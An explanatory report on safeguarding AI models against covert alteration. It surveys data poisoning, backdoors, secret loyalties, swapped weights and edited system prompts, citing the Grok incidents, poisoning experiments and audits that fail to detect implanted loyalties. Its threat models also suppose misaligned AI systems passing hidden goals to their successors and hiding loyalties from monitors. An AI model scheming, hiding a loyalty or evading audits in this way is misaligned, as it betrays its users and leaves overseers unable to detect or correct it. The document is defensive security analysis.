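# Protecting powerful AI systems from covert alteration by any actor

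## What covert alteration means and what there is to protect

Large AI models are computer programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers learned from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI train them, run them in data centres and let customers use them over a network to answer questions, write software, draft reports and, increasingly, carry out tasks unsupervised. Many customers use the same model at once, so a change to it reaches all of them, and most have no good way to notice.

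Covert alteration is a change to an AI system's behaviour that someone hides from people entitled to know about it or to approve it. The altered model might write insecure code for one country's government, or lean towards one company whenever a certain law comes up. In information security, the property that such a change destroys is called integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies the term to AI systems, which have integrity if they are free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise their outputs or behaviour.

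### How a model comes to behave as it does

A developer starts with trillions of words of training data, most of them copied from public web pages. In pre-training, software has the model predict each next word fragment in a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and slightly adjusts the model's numbers to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. The developer then turns it into an assistant through post-training on smaller, mostly private datasets, such as sample answers written by people and ratings of the model's own answers.

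All this produces the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, as training goes on.

Other layers sit around the weights. The model spec (Anthropic calls its own a constitution) states how the model should behave. Developers use it to write or grade training examples, so a new sentence in the spec may change nothing until somebody trains the model on it. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, takes effect immediately. The serving software loads the weights onto chips, puts the system prompt before the user's question, runs filters over the answer and sends it back.

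Someone can alter the system at each of these layers, but the access they need varies enormously, and altering the training data may require none. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator has for years posted jailbreaks, texts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, on the social network X. xAI trained its model Grok 4 on posts from X, and according to Banerjee, who also wrote a post on AI integrity, typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this, but it is still a fair demonstration that public text can plant a working trigger in a commercial product. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* advises developers to ask whether they can verify that a data source is free of manipulation, for example through cryptographic signatures, but ordinary web pages carry no such signatures.

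Post-training data and model weights are mostly private, so tampering with either usually requires inside access. An intruder or employee who reaches the machines that serve the model can replace the weights file with one trained elsewhere, without touching the training data. Changes to the serving software can be even smaller, such as switching off a filter or sending certain customers' questions to a different model.

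A system prompt is text that can be changed in a text editor. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* records one such answer to a question about a baseball player's salary. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's review process.

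A reviewer can read a changed prompt or a changed line of ordinary code, but cannot read changed weights in the same way. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes AI systems as "not truly engineered", which in practice means there is no design document to compare the finished weights against. Banerjee and Aarne stress that poisoned training examples leave no obvious traces in the final system. Cruder damage is easier to find. Setting a block of weights to zero or adding random noise to them makes the model's error rate jump, and developers who log that rate at every checkpoint will have a record of it. Banerjee would not be surprised if companies in a hurry skip checking that record.

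### An invented system for the worked examples

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. In a common arrangement, one company trains and runs the model, and users send it text over the network and get text back without ever holding the weights. Ministries use it to draft briefings and sort applications, and firms use it to write code and deal with customers. If the company loaded a different model overnight, the only sign to these users would be a difference in the answers.

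### Why a well-guarded secret can still be a tampered one

Security specialists and US federal law both divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. GovInfo's *Title 44* defines confidentiality as preserving restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and availability as timely and reliable access. Stealing the example model's weights breaches confidentiality, planting a hidden behaviour in them breaches integrity, and disabling the data centre breaches availability.

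Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is neglected compared with secrecy and availability. An outage costs a company money the same day, so market incentives already protect availability. Secrecy at least has a detailed framework, in RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity.

The work on theft mostly doesn't cover tampering, because a thief has to get a terabyte of data out, while someone who wants to change the model has to get something in. What they put in can be tiny. A system prompt of 10,000 characters is about one hundred-millionth the size of the example model's weights. Poisoned web pages get in because the company collects them itself. Monitoring only outgoing traffic would stop the theft but miss both alterations.

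RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to protecting AI systems, recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit to protect both confidentiality and integrity. This is reasonable for a file on a disk, provided the method also checks that nobody has modified the encrypted file. But the serving software has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the training software has to be able to write new ones. Encryption also doesn't help if the training data was poisoned, because the model was already compromised when it was encrypted. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes at all, has the same limitation. Banerjee recommends regularly checking the running weights against a reference hash, which would expose a swap but not weights that were already bad when the company computed the hash.

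Weights can also have integrity without secrecy. If the company published its weights for anyone to download, they would no longer be secret, but anyone could compute the hash and confirm that their copy matched the official one. Secrecy does help integrity a little, since an attacker with a stolen copy can rehearse changes at leisure and prepare a convincing replacement. The measures that keep weights secret are therefore worth maintaining, but they are not a defence against alteration.

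### Covert is one thing, unauthorised another

Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers modifications that are secret *or* unauthorised, so either property is enough. Authorisation depends on the organisation's rules, and secrecy depends on who knows about the change. Every combination of the two could occur at the example company.

| | Open | Covert |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | The company publishes a new model spec and retrains the model on it. | The chief executive has the model favour the company in briefings to ministries and tells only two engineers. |
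| **Unauthorised** | An employee rewrites the system prompt in protest and announces it. | An intruder swaps in weights with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. |

Ordinary security thinking handles the chief executive's case worst, because the change is authorised within the company but hidden from everyone else who matters. The order may be valid under the company's own rules. Every password was correct, and every log entry shows an employee doing what the boss asked. But the board was never told, the ministries are reading slanted briefings, and the public does not know that a supplier is influencing the law through those briefings.

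Researchers working on integrity had recognised by 1990 that a change can be authorised and still be improper. Sandhu and Jajodia (1990) defined integrity in terms of "improper" modification and concluded that what counts as improper depends on the context. For systems that track an organisation's assets, they borrowed a rule from the computer scientists Clark and Wilson that forbids certain changes to every user, "even if authorized". The rule arose from concern about fraud in the accounts.

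If the same change were made openly, with the published model spec stating that the model favours its maker's commercial interests, ministries could object or switch suppliers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. It argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company writes into its spec, whereas secret ones are designed to escape all three. Disclosure is not always enough, because a ministry with no other supplier may dislike the spec and still have to use the model.

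A company can keep details of a change confidential without making the change covert. If it adds a filter against questions about building bombs, it has good reason to keep the exact wording secret. The change is covert only if the company hides it from people entitled to know, and letting auditors inspect the filter on request is a reasonable way to avoid that. Who is entitled to know is partly a political question, to be considered alongside who may authorise the rules on what the system is used for.

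A model's behaviour alone can't establish that anyone altered it. In July 2025, Grok 4 was looking up the stated views of Elon Musk, xAI's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of the model having information about its own origins. If that is right, nobody covertly altered Grok 4. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* still uses the case to illustrate what a hidden loyalty could look like in a deployed system, because unintended behaviour of this kind and a hidden loyalty would look alike from outside. Telling them apart requires a credible record of who changed what in the model.

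### When the suspect holds the keys

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another post by Banerjee, defines integrity to mean that "no actor can make unauthorized or secret edits" to weights, training data or training infrastructure. This demanding standard covers outside attackers, employees, governments, other AI systems and the people who run the safeguards. Access controls and logs depend on people to manage access and read the logs. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review of that access. One precedent they cite is Volkswagen, which agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle allegations that it had cheated emissions tests and deceived its customers.

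The risk from executives depends a good deal on how many people they need. Today a chief executive who wants to make a hidden change to a model probably has to involve engineers, and every engineer is a potential witness. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how that protection could disappear. A chief executive who has replaced staff with obedient AI systems could direct them to make the next generation secretly loyal, without any other human knowing. This scenario is about a future company and isn't evidence that anyone has tried it, but the mechanism is simple and gets easier as AI systems do more of the work of building AI systems.

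The Grok affair shows a milder version of the problem. In February 2025, Grok briefly suppressed sources that discussed how Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for an unapproved prompt change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Three months later, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI also blamed on an unauthorized change. Both times the company investigated itself and announced the result. Its account may be accurate, but outsiders had little to check it against.

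*A research agenda for secret loyalties* asks developers to adopt "zero-trust governance" of the training pipeline, in which the system checks every request for access, including requests from executives. This is sensible, but a chief executive who can repeal the rule can escape it. People whom the company's leadership can neither dismiss nor overrule must therefore control some of the approvals and hold some of the evidence. Giving all of the approvals and evidence to a government would not solve the problem, since a government may want covert changes of its own.

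### Prevent, detect, limit, recover

A safeguard can prevent a covert change, detect it, limit its effect or help people recover from it. Few safeguards do more than two of these well, so it helps to ask which ones a given safeguard is meant to do.

In May 2025 xAI's code review failed to prevent an unapproved prompt change. Detection was quick, mainly because the change was so clumsy that users could hardly miss it. A prompt that tilted answers slightly on a few topics might have lasted for months. Recovery was easy, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Afterwards xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes to improve prevention. To improve detection, it published its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

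Banerjee and Aarne sort the defences for AI into four approaches. Securing the infrastructure mostly prevents alteration. Auditing the data keeps out some poisoned data and helps trace what got in. Auditing the finished model detects alteration. The fourth approach, which they call AI control, is to monitor a model in use and block harmful actions on the assumption that it may be compromised. This both detects alteration and limits the harm. They do not list recovery as a separate approach, though it should be one.

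If someone swapped the example model's weights last night, the company can copy back a clean checkpoint; at one gigabyte per second, a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. If poisoned data entered during pre-training, every checkpoint saved since then is suspect, and the company may have to train the model again. Restoring the model also doesn't fix the work it did while altered. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with a fictional coding model that spends nine months inserting vulnerabilities into American software before anyone finds out. Banks and agencies then have to rewrite code because they can't tell which parts are sound. Banerjee doubts that such a broad backdoor would get through testing unnoticed, and thinks a narrower one would be harder to detect but do less damage. In either case, someone still has to find and fix the affected work. A ministry that learns in October that its model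 was compromised in March needs to know which briefings and application decisions came from the altered version, and it can find out only if somebody was keeping records in March.

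## Listing who could alter the system and by which route

To keep the right records in March, the invented company has to know by February what kinds of change it is looking for. Security specialists work this out through threat modelling, in which they list the parts of a system that someone could change, find out who can change each one, and ask what those people might want and what would hold them back. It is best to start with access, because the company can look up which accounts can overwrite the weights file, but not which of its engineers a foreign intelligence service has recruited or what its chief executive will be tempted to do in three years.

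### What an altered model might do

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests, and they think it is unlikely for now, though they expect that to change if AI becomes central to weapons programmes. They worry more about subversion, which they split by sophistication.

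The crudest form is ideological bias, such as a model favouring the Chinese Communist Party whenever politics comes up. This could do a lot of harm because it would reach every user, but evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking politically sensitive questions. Removing it is harder, as is agreeing on what a neutral answer would be. Backdoors are more difficult to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and the trigger need not be a password. Banerjee and Aarne give the examples of a coding model that adds subtle flaws only when the context suggests US government software, and a military drone that fails to engage targets carrying a certain mark.

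The most sophisticated form of covert alteration is the secret loyalty, which Banerjee and Aarne define as a model that schemes for the actor it serves across many situations, without needing a trigger. They judged that the models available when they wrote were not capable enough for this, but might be in the near future. Other researchers use the term more broadly. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes two scales. One is how widely the loyalty activates, from a single trigger to any occasion the model judges suitable. The other is how freely the model chooses how to act on it. At the bottom of both scales, a secret loyalty is hardly different from a backdoor. A claim that a model is secretly loyal may therefore mean much less than Banerjee and Aarne's worst case.

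### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. An intelligence service has money, patience and a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about, and it can break in over the network, recruit an employee or go through a supplier. But a state caught tampering with an American company's model risks sanctions and retaliation, and it may not want to use up a rare software flaw on a minor target.

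Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely to alter a system covertly. Insiders already have access and know where monitoring is weak, but they face prosecution if caught. That deterrent is uncertain, however. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court that has tested whether the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers an employee who subverts a model through access the employer gave them.

A misaligned AI system has goals its developers did not intend. AI companies use their models to write code and want them to do AI research, so such a system could have the same direct access as an engineer and a motive to pass its goals on to its successor. The company can only retrain it or shut it down, since nobody can prosecute it. Terrorist groups, the last entry on the list, have much more limited means, and Banerjee and Aarne expect them to be limited to crude poisoning of public data.

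They leave out cybercriminals because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. They consider a scheme in which someone biases a model that hedge funds consult and then trades on the result, but think it too unpredictable to be worth the trouble. This seems right for most criminals, but less obviously so in the case of the invented company, because ministries use its model to sort applications and some applicants would pay well for a favourable decision.

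The home government is a more serious omission. Banerjee and Aarne were writing for the US government, and the states on their list are America's adversaries. Banerjee's later post, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, does include senior officials in the US and allied governments among the people a model might secretly serve. Unlike a foreign intelligence service, a home government may also be able to order the company to make a change and keep quiet about it.

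Banerjee and Aarne single out executives among insiders because senior leaders can override controls and influence reviews, and because they expect executives to face unusual temptation. If one company's AI suddenly leapt ahead, its chief executive could use secretly loyal agents to shape policy and public debate. News networks and social media platforms already enforce a viewpoint through editorial policy, so enforcing loyalty in an AI may seem like a small step to people inside the company. Banerjee's post adds that executives and technical leads can use versions of the model that don't refuse harmful requests, and that their jobs will be among the last that AI replaces. The precedents that Banerjee and Aarne cite, Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen, show that executives can hide wrongdoing, but not that any of them has tampered with a model. Junior engineers still belong on the list because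 they handle training data and weights every day and attract less attention than a chief executive.

### The routes, and the access each one needs

Anyone who can publish a web page can try to alter a model through its public training data. Pliny, whose posts on X became a trigger in Grok 4, also placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on. Banerjee and Aarne report that this let users get past the model's safety rules, and they treat it as a deliberate attack. The attacker can't control whether the company collects the page, whether it filters the page out, or whether training on the page has any effect.

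*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the once-common assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, which would put large models out of reach because they train on so much. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents taught a fairly harmless backdoor, in which the model should produce gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase.

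The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

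If 250 documents were also enough for the invented trillion-parameter model, and the company trained it on 20 word fragments per parameter as Souly and colleagues did, about one fragment in 48 million would be poisoned. But nobody has shown that the number holds at that size, and Banerjee and Aarne go beyond the evidence in suggesting that it may hold for models of any size. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they skipped the step of getting them there, which a real attacker controls least. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The main result did carry over to fine-tuning, a form of post-training. When the poisoned examples taught a model to comply with harmful requests, their number again mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues give good reason to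 think that a bigger training set is not much protection in itself.

Altering private training data requires access to the company's own datasets or to the people who supply them. Contractors often gather this material, and an attacker could get a job with one. User ratings are a partial exception, because if the company trains on them, an organised group of ordinary users could push the model towards answers the group likes. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet private data less carefully than public data because they expect attackers to come from outside. An insider can also read the company's data filters before deciding what to plant.

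To swap the weights, an attacker needs either write access to the servers or storage, or a say in which model is deployed. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about swaps than about direct edits to the weights, which are easier to detect. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee thinks that an attacker who broke into the storage or deployment systems would probably be caught, and that it would be easier to persuade colleagues to adopt the altered model as the official one. If so, the list of routes should include the meeting that approves new models as well as the storage servers.

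Altering the system prompt requires only permission to edit a text file. Banerjee still finds it implausible that anyone would write a secret loyalty there in plain words, since the attacker would have to hide it from both colleagues and users. Coded text that only the model can read would be harder to spot, but the attacker would also need to have altered the model. A prompt can also do damage indirectly, by containing the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights.

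A change to the model spec takes effect more slowly, but whoever edits the spec can alter the next model without touching a dataset or a weights file. Banerjee also lists the components around the model, such as the document stores it searches, and rates AI agents that do research as the highest risk. An attacker with access to such agents could ask them to find a new way to alter the system.

### A secret loyalty in the laboratory

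*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, claims that people can already train secret loyalties into openly downloadable models, and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, in which the auditor can only enter text and read the model's output.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, altered three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to favour one politician, unnamed in the paper. The models were meant to encourage users who voiced extreme views to act on them if doing so would help this politician, and otherwise to behave like ordinary assistants. In test conversations that met this condition, all three models encouraged the user about 70% of the time. When a different politician stood to gain, they did so at most once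 in 100 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with varying amounts of inside knowledge. None of five questioning techniques detected anything when auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what sort of conversation triggered it. Knowing the politician's name helped, but even then no technique exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts. Petri, an automated auditing tool, also could not reliably distinguish altered models from unaltered ones without the name.

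Reading the training data worked much better. An AI monitor that rated sampled conversations for suspicious content picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though its precision fell as their share shrank. This is encouraging for a company that checks its own data, but it does little for the ministries, which never see the data, or for anyone who suspects the person in charge of the monitor.

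Lamerton and Roger used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far their results apply to the largest commercial models. They also tested only black-box audits. The loyalty they studied was much harder to install than a simple backdoor. A fixed-trigger backdoor took hold within 1,000 examples, whereas the models in the dilution tests saw roughly 48,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. Fewer might be enough, but the difference suggests that an attacker who wants to install a loyalty rather than a trigger will probably need access to the private data.

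The position paper's research agenda calls for more work of this kind, including building models with broader loyalties for study, testing existing defences on them and finding out which ways of installing a loyalty are practical. It also proposes studying whether the classifiers that companies use as safeguards can carry backdoors, and whether anyone can detect and remove a loyalty after training. Some of these results would also help attackers, which is a good reason to publish the findings without the construction details.

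### What is known about intent in the Grok cases

xAI blamed the prompt change of February 2025, which shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers about the two men stayed softer even after xAI removed the instruction. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training. That is possible, but a routine model update or different search results could have had the same effect, and outsiders had no way to tell.

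The change of 14 May was clearly deliberate. According to xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The public doesn't know who wrote it or why. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI also didn't explain how an unauthorised person could have such extensive access to the prompt, or why nobody noticed at first. Musk had repeatedly amplified the "white genocide" claim, which is a reason to ask whether he ordered the change but isn't evidence that he did. Grok told some users that it had instructions to treat the claim as real, but a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence.

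The altered prompt may have done more damage than its author intended. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The prompt reportedly told it to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, and The Decoder thinks Grok may have applied this to the Holocaust too. xAI's decision to publish its prompts is a sensible response, since many more people can now spot a bad edit, but it would not reveal a change made through training.

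Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering, but there is no good evidence that anyone intended this. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The reasoning log in *Grok* (Willison, 2025) shows that the model searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Another user saw Grok look for its own past statements instead and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. The position paper says that the model consulted one person's views "systematically", which is a little strong for such variable behaviour, although *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) also reports similar searches on abortion and immigration.

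Grok recited its system prompt on request, and Willison found no instruction in it to consult Musk. He guessed that the habit came from the model's knowledge of its own origins, and xAI later gave the same explanation. Four days after his post, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The explanation is plausible and the change was quick, but the habit did not come from the prompt, so the new line may only suppress it without removing the cause.

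### How large is the threat?

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* argues that data poisoning could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. It describes a hypothetical model that secretly aims to advance one person's interests and to spread the same loyalty to other powerful AI systems. If that model did nearly all of a company's AI research, it could tamper with its successors, and a single alteration would carry through to every later model. Forethought fears that the person these models served could then seize power with few human helpers.

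In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee sets three conditions for catastrophic harm from a secretly loyal AI. The attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty without side effects that give it away, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. He thinks the first condition already holds or nearly does, and that the third will hold once AI can automate AI research. He is least sure that a model could hide its loyalty, because companies can monitor a model's reasoning far more closely than anyone can monitor a human spy's. He expects a serious risk within a few years.

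The same post argues that defenders have several advantages that they lack against accidental misalignment. One is that a human attacker will probably have to tell an AI research agent what to do in fairly plain language. The company can therefore monitor what its staff write to the agents, which is easier than monitoring the agents themselves. This should work well against a rogue engineer, but it works badly against a chief executive who controls the monitoring or an attacker who prepares the change on computers elsewhere.

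Banerjee also points out that a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised every AI company, so a government could have models from different companies check each other's work. The invented ministries would need a second supplier to do this. But Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the others, leaving no comparable model to check its model against. Another advantage is that a company that catches an attacker can dismiss and prosecute them, whereas accidental misalignment may return in the next training run. He concedes that this is less true when the attacker is a state.

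His most practical argument is that the list of likely principals is short enough for auditors to test for loyalty to each in turn. He counts about 25 high-priority principals, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to the training systems. Lamerton and Roger's results give this some support. In their mid-sized model, direct questions that included the right name exposed the loyalty in five of 30 attempts, while unaltered models produced no confirmed hits. But 150 attempts with the right name found nothing in the model trained on the most diluted poison, so an auditor working through the list would have cleared it.

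Banerjee also suggests that defenders could carry out the attack on a model of their own to learn what traces it leaves, though he calls this a weak claim. An attacker who knows the audits can practice evading them in the same way.

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Banerjee claims only that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, which is itself hard to defend against. He also isn't confident that companies have the necessary monitoring in place. The argument about coups leaves out ordinary harms such as slanted briefings and weak code, which don't require a scheming model or automated research. Grok's prompt changes required only editing text. The invented company has enough reason to guard these routes whether or not Forethought is right about coups.

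Its list might look like this, with the home government added to Banerjee and Aarne's actors.

| Route | Access needed | Who could use it | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | None | States, terrorists, lone hobbyists | They can't control what the company collects or keeps |
| User ratings | Ordinary user accounts, preferably many | States, organised groups of users | It works only if the company trains on ratings |
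| Private training data | Write access to the datasets, or a job with a contractor | Engineers, recruits of a foreign state, a misaligned AI system that helps with training | Prosecution; poisoned examples may stay on file for investigators |
| Swapped weights | Write access to servers or storage, or a say in which model goes live | States after a break-in, engineers, executives, a misaligned AI system, the home government by order | Hash checks; colleagues who have to approve the model |
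| System prompt | Permission to edit a text file | Employees with that permission, executives, intruders | Colleagues and users may read it; crude changes show up within hours |
| Model spec | Authority over the document, or access to the copy used in training | Executives, engineers, the home government by order | Nothing happens until the next training run; readers can compare versions if the spec is public |
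| AI research agents | Permission to give them instructions | Executives, engineers, the agents themselves if misaligned | Logs of the instructions, provided somebody independent reads them |

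## Isolating the computers physically

Several of these routes begin with somebody breaking into the company's machines over a network, often from another country. The most direct defence is an air gap, which means that a computer system has no network connection to the outside. Few commercial systems have one, because each of their connections is useful to somebody. The company can still remove connections in stages.

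### From a separate network to a vetted chip

The mildest measure is a separate network for the machines that hold the weights. Staff read email and browse the web on office computers, which can reach the weights only through a few controlled gateways. If an employee falls for a fake login page, the intruder gets into the office network but still has to get through a gateway. But gateways run software, which has flaws its makers haven't found. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that after a hacking-tool developer finds such a flaw, a median of five years passes before an outsider finds it too.

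A one-way link, or data diode, replaces the gateway with hardware that can carry data in only one direction. In the optical version, one end has a light source and the other has only a detector, so no command can reverse the flow. A link that carries data only inwards helps to keep secrets, but it can still deliver poisoned text. If the link carries data only outwards, the secure network can send out its records and nobody outside can send anything back through it. RAND recommends using one-way links to copy monitoring logs to a separate network, where the people the logs describe can't edit them. This is one of the most useful items in the report for a company that may need trustworthy records from March.

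With a full air gap, data enters and leaves only on drives or discs that people carry. RAND also recommends that the company physically remove wireless antennas, cameras, speakers and USB ports from the isolated machines, since an intruder could re-enable anything that was only disabled in software. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe an isolated network that covers several sites joined by encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. They say they don't know whether even this would keep a capable state out of a long-distance line.

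Computers also leak information through the radio signals they give off and the power they draw, and a nearby eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct what they are processing. The countermeasures, known by the US government codename TEMPEST, include shielded rooms and filtered power supplies. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of these measures outside classified sites. Shielding matters less for covert alteration than for theft, because eavesdropping doesn't change a model's weights. But it could protect the passwords and cryptographic keys needed to authorise a change.

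For the building, Thiergart and colleagues borrow the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Staff enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort.

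Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other security measure. They want companies to buy from several suppliers where possible, X-ray critical components, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. But buyers may not have much choice of supplier. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a warning that China controls the industries making most of the generators, transformers and other critical parts. Although that warning is about China delaying repairs, not tampering, a company that depends on a supplier can't easily drop it on suspicion of tampering.

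### RAND's highest security level

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Security Level 5 (SL5) is for a system that could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. RAND's main requirement is to keep every copy of the weights on a completely isolated network or inside special tamper-resistant devices. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network, and several people must approve anything that does.

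Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. Staff inspect the machines about once a week for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden devices. All software and hardware comes from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source. The site has eight independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other seven fail. If the system goes down, staff may not plug in an outside device to fix it, however long the outage lasts.

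In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. SecurityWeek, covering the report, wrote that the measures could take five years to put in place. The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. SL5 is therefore better read as an informed guess at what would work than as a guarantee.

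It is also a guess about theft. RAND's report covers only the stealing, copying or mimicking of weights, so the monthly cap applies only to outgoing data. Most of the measures still help against alteration, because an intruder who can't reach the machines can't change what is on them. Thiergart and colleagues make integrity an explicit goal and treat incoming data as a possible attack. They require all outside data to wait in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags.

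Their draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. It wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to arrange. Even this schedule may be too slow, because SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have automated AI research if current trends continue, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology. Forethought worries about that period because a secretly loyal model could then tamper with its successors. Meanwhile, construction of new data centres continues, and according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, they are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. NIST, the US standards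 agency, published a first draft of its threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), only in July.

The cost is high enough that companies are unlikely to pay it alone. Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale sites would need tens of billions of dollars. He wants the US government to own the sites, starting with small pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones. He argues that the market won't build them because a company's profits don't suffer in peacetime if a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in wartime.

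RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It presents a design for SL5 centres that uses one-way links and mathematically verified components, and RAND says builders could implement it today with proven technology. This conflicts less with RAND's 2024 verdict than it appears to, because the new centres would only run trained models, with fixed software, few connections and tight limits on who may enter. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for general use. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim that they could be built today rests on engineering judgement and not yet on a working site.

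Isolation also burdens staff. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about protecting research know-how, says that keeping out the most capable states could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication. A company competing for a few hundred researchers will be reluctant to impose such restrictions.

### What gets across an air gap

Stuxnet, the best-known attack to cross an air gap, covertly altered how machinery ran at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered the malicious program in 2010. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, and the usual account is that Stuxnet came in on USB drives. It drove the centrifuges at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. RAND notes that it used at least four flaws that the software's makers did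 not know about.

Stuxnet is only one case, so it doesn't show how often air gaps fail, but it does show how they make an attack harder. The attackers had to prepare their program in advance, find a way to get it carried inside, and let it work without their guidance. A state can do that, though most criminals can't. The attackers also didn't need to get anything out, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped them.

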